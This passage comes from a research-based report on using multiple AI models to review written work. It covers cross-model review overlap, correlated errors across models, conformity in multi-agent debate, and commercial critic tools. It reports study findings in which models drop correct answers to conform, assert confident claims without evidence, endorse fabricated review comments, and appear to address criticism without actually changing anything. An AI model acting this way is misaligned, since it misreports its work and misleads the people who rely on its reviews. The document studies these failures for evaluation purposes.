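Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between. A common measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of errors that both reviewers found by the number that at least one of them found. If the two catch rates are a and b and the Jaccard index is J, then:

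combined catch rate = (a + b)/(1 + J)

The sum a + b double-counts the errors that both reviewers catch, and dividing by 1 + J corrects for this. The table applies the formula to two reviewers that each catch 40 percent of the errors.

| Jaccard index | Errors both find | Errors at least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared finds) | 0% | 80% |
| 0.25 (unrelated finds) | 16% | 64% |
| 0.41 | 23% | 57% |
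| 1 (identical finds) | 40% | 40% |

The index also depends on how many errors each reviewer catches. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors independently, they both catch the same 64 percent and at least one catches 96 percent, so the index is 0.67. A low index can therefore simply mean that neither reviewer finds many errors.

### GPT and Gemini review Claude's work

Song measured this overlap in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reusing the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with their 150 planted errors, from the earlier test of fresh sessions. Three outside models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash) each reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it. Song analysed these 540 new sessions together with the 360 earlier reviews by Claude, giving 900 sessions in ten conditions. The table compares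 reviewers that saw only the finished work, in percentages.

| Reviewer | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

None of the outside models had an F1 significantly different from Claude's. Flash gave no advantage, so being a different model did not make up for its being weaker than Claude. Flash scored about the same as Claude reviewing its own work in the original chat (27.1), and it scored 24.0 when it also had the request.

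Claude and GPT-5.4 together found more of the planted errors than two Claude sessions did. In the first run, Claude's fresh session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so the pair found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two fresh Claude sessions found 64 between them, or 42.7 percent. The difference of 14 points is statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from 6.7 to 22.0. When Song recombined the runs, even the worst mixed pair (44.7 percent) found more than the best pair of Claude sessions.

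However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude sessions combined. Much of the mixed pair's lead may therefore come from replacing a weaker second reviewer with a stronger one. Song checked this by comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT pair found 76. The 4.1-point difference has an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could easily be due to chance. An employee with access to a better reviewer than Claude might do nearly as well by running it twice as by using a mixed pair.

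Some details of the experiment may also have favoured GPT. Most of Claude's fresh reviews in the first run were in English, unlike the others, which may have lowered their scores against the Korean answer key. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder was open to it, so it may have had access to the answer key, though none of its findings mention it. The comparison also counts only the errors each pair found, not the false alarms added by pooling two reviews.

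The overlap figures give some support to the idea that different models miss different errors. Two fresh sessions of the same model shared 52 to 59 percent of the planted errors they found. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46 percent, and Claude and Flash shared 37 percent, though the Flash figure may be lower partly because Flash found so few errors. Claude's fresh sessions and its self-reviews shared 60 percent, so removing the conversation seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude found.

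### What the outside reviewers were good at

The choice of reviewer mattered most for the ten technical tutorials, where each of the six outside conditions had a higher F1 (30 to 42 percent) than any of the four Claude conditions (17 to 25 percent). On code, however, a fresh Claude session scored higher than the best outside reviewer (40.7 against 37.2 percent). Song suggests that Claude understands the structure of its own code better, while another model brings different expectations of a document. That is a guess, and with only ten pieces per category, the differences could owe a lot to chance. The bus-lane report resembles the tutorials more than the code.

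GPT-5.4, given the original request, caught 53 percent of the internal contradictions and 58 percent of the wrong facts, compared with 37 and 48 percent for a fresh Claude session. It caught only slightly more of the omissions, 21 percent compared with 19. The same weakness on omissions appeared in Fox and colleagues' doctors' notes, and having a second model read only the finished text seems to do little to reduce it.

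A different model can also wrongly flag something real because its own knowledge is incomplete. According to a keyword count that nobody checked by hand, 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms came from such gaps, and 136 of those were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. An outside reviewer might spot the nonexistent journal article in the bus-lane report, but it might also reject a genuine one published after its training ended, so the employee would have to look up both.

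A third model caught few additional errors. When Song added a Gemini 2.5 Pro review to those by Claude and GPT-5.4, the share of planted errors found rose from 56.7 to 58.0 percent.

Evidence from outside this set of 30 pieces is mixed. On 12 news articles with 43 known errors, three reviews by Claude found 55.8 percent of the errors, three by GPT-5.4 found 76.7 percent, and all six together found 86.0 percent. Some of the gain from combining them likely came from doing more reviews, regardless of which model did them. At most 15.5 percent of any reviewer's findings matched a known error.

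Song also reanalysed published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark for detecting errors in model answers. A mixed pair of reviewers caught only 0.5 points more than two reviews by the model that had written the answers, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Mixing raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on GPT-4's answers and lowered both on Llama 2's. It therefore seems to have changed how readily the reviewers objected. Pei Liu found the same effect when dividing checks among instances of one model. The ReaLMistake reviewers date from early 2024, so the result may not apply to current models.

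### Why different models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common there can end up in all of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

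The random baseline is easy to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Whatever the cause, an error passes review if the writer and the reviewer both make it. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark those of weaker models. The weaker models got credit for wrong answers that matched the marking model's, which overstated their accuracy.

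Choosing a reviewer from another company helps only modestly. After allowing for other differences, Kim and colleagues found that having the same maker raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 points on the two leaderboards. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different makers. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they share may be the hardest to catch.

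In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, which limits how much a vote can help. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote discards a right answer that only a few models gave. Review teams that keep every finding avoid this problem, but someone then needs a source to decide which of the lone objections are correct.

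Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much independent judgement a panel contains. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

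effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8 percent. On two further datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

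All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Still, readers would probably expect nine models that agree to be wrong much less often.

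### Difference against accuracy

Replacing a reviewer with one that makes different mistakes is worthwhile only if it doesn't make many more of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

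p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 30 percent of false claims.

| Share each model accepts | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |

The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found across pairs of 15 open models, one for pairs from the same family and one for pairs from different families. In this example, lowering the correlation from the same-family average to the different-family average removes about 2 points of shared error, while making both models more accurate at the same correlation removes nearly 7.

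Mixing families had an even smaller measured effect. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9 percent. When the models' judgements were read another way, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent against 8.4 for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so choosing the models carefully matters far more than whether they come from different families. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Written reviews might behave differently, although errors in the models' written answers were correlated to a similar degree.

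Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that journey times on the bus-lane route fell after the change and that they did not. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so if two models do this, they share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers. It can't expose the rest because both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so neither contradicts itself.

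### Eight models and the weaknesses that people named

Reviewing a research paper is closer to the employee's task than taking a multiple-choice test is. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues released on 3 December 2026. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Even combined, their reviews omitted 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that the conferences' human reviewers had named.

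The panel's ratings agreed with those of independent human reviewers about as well as the ratings of 2.4 to 3 people would. This is useful, but well short of the agreement eight independent reviewers would reach. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether each paper should be accepted. All nine decisions differed from the conference's on 11.2 percent of submissions when the models were given AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they were given the human reviews. With AI reviews, all nine models accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most rejected it with the human reviews. The test favors human reviews because the conferences had those same reviews when they made their decisions.

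The models are judged here against human reviews, which are rather inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), 49.5 percent of the papers that one committee accepted in 2014 were rejected by the other, and in 2021 the figure was 50.6 percent. A second group of reviewers would presumably also have missed many of the weaknesses that the first group named. Without knowing how many, it's hard to say whether 33 to 47 percent is a poor result. The models also get no credit in the main measure for real problems that only they raised.

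King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on every measure they could construct, even against well-paid experts whose reviews editors and authors considered unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

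Reviews can be good by these standards and still share blind spots. If eight models write excellent reviews that all miss the same flaw, the eighth adds little to the first.

### Cross-model reviewers in commercial products

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, both sell tools in which one company's model checks another's. GitHub's command-line coding assistant includes a critic called Rubber Duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the assistant picks a critic from a different model family, so a session that runs on Claude may get a GPT critic. The assistant usually consults it after planning a large change, partway through complex work or after writing tests. The critic can read the code but can't edit it. It sorts its objections by severity and is instructed to ignore style. The main model then decides how to respond, so it may not act on a correct objection.

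GitHub introduced Rubber Duck in April 2026 and reported a test on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The announcement doesn't give the size of that gap. If Opus scored 4 percentage points higher than Sonnet, for example, the critic would have added about 3 points. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8 percent higher than Sonnet alone.

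In one of GitHub's examples, the critic caught that the planned code would start a scheduler that quit immediately without running any jobs. In another, it caught a loop that overwrote its own results, which would have dropped three of four search categories without any error message.

That test doesn't isolate the effect of using a different model family, because it had no Claude critic for comparison. A second Sonnet session might also have caught the scheduler problem, since it too would have been reading the plan for the first time. Gandhi and colleagues' coding agents also improved with a strong critic, but again the critic's ability and its difference from the agent changed together. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for GPT sessions and upgraded the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5, but the announcement gave no new measurements.

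Microsoft's Researcher, an assistant that writes reports from online and company sources, has a similar feature called Critique. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT writes the report, then Claude checks the sources, looks for gaps and for evidence behind the main claims, and produces an improved version.

Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks in ten fields, running each task five times (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). Critique scored higher than Researcher using a single model by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, and all three gains were statistically significant. The improvement was clear in every field except academic questions and "needle in a haystack" searches, where scores varied a great deal.

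Again, GPT never reviewed its own draft in a new session, so the extra pass alone could account for the gains. A rewrite can also raise a score by organising the material better, even if the reviewer found no errors. The judge, GPT-5.2, came from the same company as the writer, but Claude had revised the text, so it is hard to predict which way any bias would run.

Researcher's other multi-model feature, Council, has a GPT and a Claude model each write a full report. A third model then summarises where the two agree and differ. For the bus-lane report, the disagreements would be the most useful part, since each one gives the employee something specific to look up. Agreement is harder to use, because it can come from a shared mistake. If both reports give an 18 percent fall in journey times, the models may have used the same reliable evaluation or picked up the same error, and the employee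 would have to open the source to find out.

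## What happens when reviewers discuss their findings?

Suppose one reviewer of the bus-lane report flags the 18 percent cut in journey times as unsupported, and another accepts it. The employee could show each reviewer the other's findings and ask both to reconsider. The discussion might help the second reviewer see the problem, or it might persuade the first to drop a correct objection. After the eight models that reviewed conference papers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that discussion improved the reviews.

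### A debate round, step by step

Researchers call this kind of exchange multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described an early version:

1. Each instance answers the question alone.
2. A program copies the other instances' answers and reasoning into each instance's context.
3. Each instance gives an updated answer.
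4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, by which time the instances usually agree.

In one example, a chest held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance guessed the number of rubies and answered 225 gems in total. The other correctly answered 595. After receiving that answer, the first instance corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It changed its answer to 595 in the next round.

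Du and colleagues mostly used three instances of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Task | One instance | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions | 63.9 | – | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | – | 73.8 |

In some cases every instance was wrong at first but the group still reached the right answer, which a vote on the first answers can't do. But each of the first three tasks had only 100 questions, so debate's lead over voting in school maths could be due to chance. The biography score is also weak evidence that debate reduces invented facts, because it measured whether biographies of computer scientists agreed with a list of known facts and could miss an invented claim about anything else.

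Du and colleagues found that model instances debating each other were rather "agreeable" and sometimes settled confidently on a wrong answer. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better results.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 later studies that kept the basic design. In most of them, every instance read every other instance's full answer, and a vote then decided the final answer. The survey attributes this to convention, since few researchers had compared the alternatives systematically.

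### Discussion or a second attempt?

A model in a debate sees other answers and also gets a second attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these two effects. They ran ten copies of one small model for three rounds on maths problems with unusually large numbers and on difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' answers. In one control, each copy revised its own answer alone, and in another, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. The most common answer always counted as the team's answer. The table shows the percentage correct after three rounds.

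| Model and test | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, maths | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exams | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, exams | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored below revising alone in every comparison and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. It scored significantly worse than the higher-scoring control for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. On maths problems, reading about an unrelated problem helped Qwen more than reading about the one it was solving. The unrelated text was still sound reasoning, so it may have contained useful methods.

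Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found much the same with a larger model. Five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions. Where the five disagreed, 37 percent of the answers changed when an instance reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. Without that control, those changes would have been attributed to discussion.

On the disputed questions, individual instances were right 45.9 percent of the time after reading the others' answers and reasoning, compared with 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote was right on 77.35 percent of all questions in both cases, because discussion corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Individual gains don't always change the vote. If three of five instances are already right, persuading the other two makes no difference.

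According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and colleagues also found in earlier work that the accuracy of debating and independent instances doesn't differ significantly when both choose their final answer by the same method.

### How a correct answer gets lost

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three failures in their debates:

- **Conformity:** a copy adopts the most common answer from the previous round. The highest rate was 85.5 percent, for Qwen on the exam questions.
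- **Abandoned reasoning:** a copy with the right answer gives a wrong one in the next round. The highest rate was 70.0 percent, for Ministral on the maths problems.
- **A lost vote:** at least one copy has the right answer, but the team chooses another. Ministral's copies included a right answer to 53.0 percent of the maths problems, but the team got only 20.7 percent right, a gap of 32.3 points.

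These maximums overstate the usual harm. The conformity rate includes copies that joined a correct majority. On the exam questions, Qwen's copies corrected 18.9 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9 percent of their right ones. Outside Ministral's maths debates, copies abandoned only 7 to 21 percent of their right answers.

Truncated replies may also partly explain Ministral's maths results, both the 70.0 percent and the 32.3 points, because each reply was limited to 350 tokens. On the exam questions, the same limit made 82.2 percent of its replies unusable until the researchers raised it to 1,024, but they kept the lower limit for maths.

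Even without debate, a team can choose a wrong answer when one of its copies has the right one. When Qwen's copies revised their maths answers alone, the share of problems that at least one copy got right was 9.3 points higher than the share the team got right. In debate, the gap was 5.7 points. For Llama, it was 13.7 points after revising alone and 9.3 after debate. Better evidence of harm is that debate left fewer right answers to choose from. At least one Llama copy had the right answer to 54.7 percent of the maths problems after revising alone, but to only 48.7 percent after debate. Ministral's copies solved 100 maths cases by revising alone that they failed by debating, and in 56 of those, most copies had the right answer when the debate began.

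All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was assigned a role. In a preliminary check, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed even more conformity, at 95.4 percent. The experiment did not test whether larger models with distinct review tasks would do better.

A discussion is most likely to lose the findings that only one reviewer made, even though people add reviewers partly to catch defects that the others miss. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o four other answers and varied how many were right. Its accuracy was 5.6 percent when none was right, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. A single correct answer seldom persuaded it against three wrong ones.

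In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments to 12 open models. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models switched to it in 13.3 percent of trials, or 6.7 percent when told to reason before answering. In Asch's experiments, people conformed about 32 percent of the time, but only 5.5 percent when one other person gave the right answer. When a participant from the same group as the majority gave the right answer, it made almost no difference to how often the models conformed.

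Meaningless group labels did affect how often the models adopted the wrong answer. Models told they were in "Group Blue" adopted it in 16.4 percent of trials when the others were also in Group Blue, and in 4.2 percent when the others were in Group Green. A team that shares findings could remove the reviewers' names first, so that reviewers judge each finding by its content.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal computations of four models facing a unanimous majority and found that those that gave in still represented their original premise. Models under pressure from a user often do the same, giving in while their written reasoning still contains the correct position.

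In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate sometimes lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, and it always did so on common-sense questions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) attributes some failures to a bias that the instances share from the start and that becomes the group's position as they conform to one another. Mixing different kinds of instances made this less likely, though the debates were simplified and had no expert roles.

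Giving more weight to the most confident reviewer may not help. In the maths debates, the stated confidence of Qwen's copies averaged 97.9 percent, but 56.1 percent of their answers were right. Confidence averaged only 2.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, warn that filtering answers by stated confidence can therefore make conformity worse. They instead train a controller to select which of the others' answers each model should read.

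### What the debaters are told to achieve

The debates described so far asked instances to answer questions. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested debate on a task closer to review, deciding whether another model's answer contains an error. They argue that debate often fails because of the goal it gives the debaters, and compared three goals:

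- In competitive debate, each model tries to convince a judge model of an assigned position.
- In consensus debate, the models try to agree.
- In collaborative debate, they add missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A judge then decides.

A competitive debater benefits from winning whether or not it is right, so its messages may give the judge no information about the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the judge does no better than without the debate. Debaters that tend to agree may drop the disagreement that would have changed the verdict. The paper's theoretical case for collaboration is less informative, because it assumes that collaborating debaters try to reduce the judge's uncertainty. Prompting them to do this doesn't guarantee that they will.

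The experiments therefore matter more. Chen and colleagues scored the debates with F2, which gives the catch rate more weight than F1 does:

F2 = 5 × precision × catch rate ÷ (4 × precision + catch rate)

The table gives average F2 over ten runs, as a percentage. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
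| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration beat the other two goals for every pair. When the two models were similarly capable, it beat the better one working alone by 2.6 and 2.1 points. Compared with working alone, collaborating with the much weaker Mistral Small raised Llama's score but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 1.5 points. The gains over a single model weren't just due to extra computation, since a collaborating pair also beat GPT-4o mini and Llama when each answered repeatedly with about the same number of tokens.

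However, F2 penalises false alarms only lightly. If 60 percent of the answers contain errors, a reviewer that flags every answer scores 88 percent. Precision and catch rate can be calculated from the F1 and F2 scores of the same run. Across the three tasks, GPT-4o mini caught 78 to 98 percent of the errors alone and 90 to 100 percent in collaboration with Llama. Nearly two thirds of the flags were correct in both cases. Catching more errors at about the same precision also means raising more false alarms, so the pair may simply have been more willing to flag answers.

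If the judge had always sided with whichever model was right, the pairs would have made 18 to 77 percent fewer mistakes than the better model alone, a much larger gain than they actually achieved. Chen and colleagues' method also skips the debate when both models initially give the same verdict. That saves tokens, but it leaves uncorrected any error that both models missed.

### A strict judge and a lenient one

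Some teams try to preserve disagreement by assigning reviewers opposite stances. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested this with six models that graded 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English texts from 1 to 5. A strict instance and a lenient one first graded separately. Over four further rounds, each read the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own. The final score was the average of the two instances' scores.

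The table compares this panel with simpler arrangements. The error is the root mean square difference from the human scores, which gives large differences extra weight. The rank correlation is 1 if the judge puts all the texts in the same order as the human graders.

| Arrangement | Error, essays | Rank correlation, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
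| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

On average, the single ordinary judge agreed most closely with human graders on every measure. Human graders gave the essays an average of 3.49, the ordinary judge 3.35 and the panel 2.90. The panel's average was lower than the midpoint between the average scores of a strict and a lenient judge working alone, which suggests that the strict judge influenced the panel more than the lenient one did.

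Song and colleagues suspected that seeing a score would pull the judges towards it. Hiding the scores made the results worse, so this pull was probably not the main cause. Using different models for the two roles didn't solve the problem either, as no mixed pair beat the best single judge, Gemma 3 27B.

The paper attributes the panel's worse results mainly to the opposed roles. The scoring errors support this, since two neutral judges came much closer to the human scores. But the essay rankings suggest that discussion itself also did harm. A strict judge working alone ranked the essays almost as well as the ordinary judge, so its severity mostly shifted the scores down. Two neutral judges in discussion ranked them clearly worse, at 0.451. Removing the roles recovered most of the panel's loss in scoring accuracy but only about a third of its loss in ranking.

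If the employee only wants to know which sections of the report are weakest, a single strict reviewer might therefore do almost as well as an ordinary one, though its absolute score would be misleading. Apart from those of undisclosed size, the models in this test had at most 27 billion parameters, and grading an essay has no definite right answer, so the results may not carry over to checking a figure against its source.

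### When correct criticism changes nothing

A correct finding is useful only if someone acts on it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, tracked what happened to criticism on 4,181 competition maths problems, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They compared two kinds of team:

- In the pipeline, a planner divided up the problem, an executor answered it, and a reviewer either approved the answer or sent it back with comments.
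- In the open discussion, three instances worked on one shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission.

After a wrong submission, each arrangement received feedback from an evaluator and could try again. A single instance had the same opportunity.

| Arrangement | First submission correct | Correct after retries | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
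| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

Discussion did well here, even before the evaluator gave any feedback. It used nearly 13 times as many tokens as the single instance, so much of its advantage may have come from extra computation. The teams barely improved scores on the easiest problems but raised them by 10 to 20 points on most of the hard ones.

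When the pipeline's reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the reviewers in the discussion. But its correct warnings changed the next answer only 33.6 percent of the time and led to a correct answer 5.1 percent of the time. In the discussion, those figures were 93.5 and 28.6 percent. In one case, the pipeline's reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

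Some of this difference comes from the rules. In the discussion, an answer needed everyone's approval to go forward, while the executor in the pipeline could set a comment aside. This helped when the reviewer was wrong. The pipeline kept a correct answer after 92 percent of false alarms, compared with 71 percent for the discussion.

Requiring the executor to acknowledge each criticism reduced the share of correct warnings that changed the answer to 17.5 percent and lowered final accuracy from 85.2 to 82.5 percent. The executor could apparently satisfy the requirement by mentioning a criticism without changing anything. Placing the criticism directly in the executor's working context raised accuracy to 86.3 percent, but only 22.7 percent of correct warnings changed the answer, a smaller share than in the original pipeline. How often a team acts on criticism therefore can't fully explain how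 well it performs.

In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise and its warnings again had less effect, though the overall ranking of the arrangements changed. An employee who has a model revise the bus-lane report after a review should compare the two versions, because a reply promising a correction doesn't show that the figure has changed.

### Requiring evidence for a disagreement

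Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tried to get the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. Their protocol adds a reviewer and a critic to the instance that writes the code:

1. The main instance writes a version of the code.
2. The reviewer examines it, and a new critic checks the review.
3. The reviewer replies, and the two continue for up to five rounds until they agree. Nobody edits the code during this exchange.
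4. If they agreed at once that there were no faults, the main instance keeps the code. Otherwise it revises the code, and the review starts again.

Freezing the code stops the instances from rewriting it while their diagnoses still differ. Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role and tested the protocol on 105 programming problems. They also tested the review exchange alone on 100 pull requests, which are proposed changes to existing software, and used GPT-5.2 to judge how well the comments matched those of the original human reviewers.

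| Method | Programming problems solved | F1 on pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and a lead reviewer | 82% | 0.501 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 0.457 |
| Adversarial Review with evidence rules | – | 0.533 |

The original protocol was the best at helping to write code but the worst at reviewing it. This may be because the main instance can ignore a mistaken suggestion without penalty when writing code, while every unsupported comment in a review lowers precision.

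In one pull request, the reviewer listed a real bug and some vague worries. The critic endorsed all of these comments and added one of its own, and the judge marked three of the five as fabricated. In another, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a genuine problem. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic withdrew its objection. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. It can look like independent confirmation because two instances end up with the same verdict.

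They then changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree with a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without such proof. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer could no longer just reply confidently and had to cite code that either confirmed the bug or ruled it out. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods compared.

That improvement needs another test, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same benchmark they used to measure it. The judge may also have penalised valid comments that the human reviewers hadn't made. The protocol's lead in writing code is similarly modest. It solved about five more problems than the next best method.

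On 500 software bugs from real projects, Adversarial Review fixed 75.2 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the larger review team and 71.6 percent for Claude Code without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as Claude Code alone. In one case, the critic corrected the reviewer's mistake and led the main instance to the real cause of a bug, which the other two methods missed. In another, the reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a function separately. The critic didn't flag this as outside the task, and the main instance added unnecessary code that made the fix fail its tests.

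The employee could apply the evidence rule to the disputed 18 percent by asking both reviewers, including the one that accepts the figure, to quote a source. If neither can, the figure should stay marked as unverified, even if the reviewers now agree.

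## Does a review team beat one model on the same budget?

Adversarial Review fixed about 18 more of the 500 software bugs than Claude Code did alone, but it used 4.5 times as many tokens. With that many tokens, Claude Code could have reasoned for longer or tried each bug several times. A team that uses more tokens can do better even if splitting the work adds nothing, so researchers have to give the single model an equal budget to test whether the team itself helps. In the credit-memo study, three runs of one reviewer did better than a team of three.

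### What counts as the same budget

Suppose the bus-lane report and its sources total 20,000 tokens. One reviewer reads them and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Five reviewers each read everything and write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Both arrangements use 5,000 reasoning tokens, but the single reviewer processes 25,000 tokens in total and the team processes 105,000, not counting the tokens needed to merge the team's findings.

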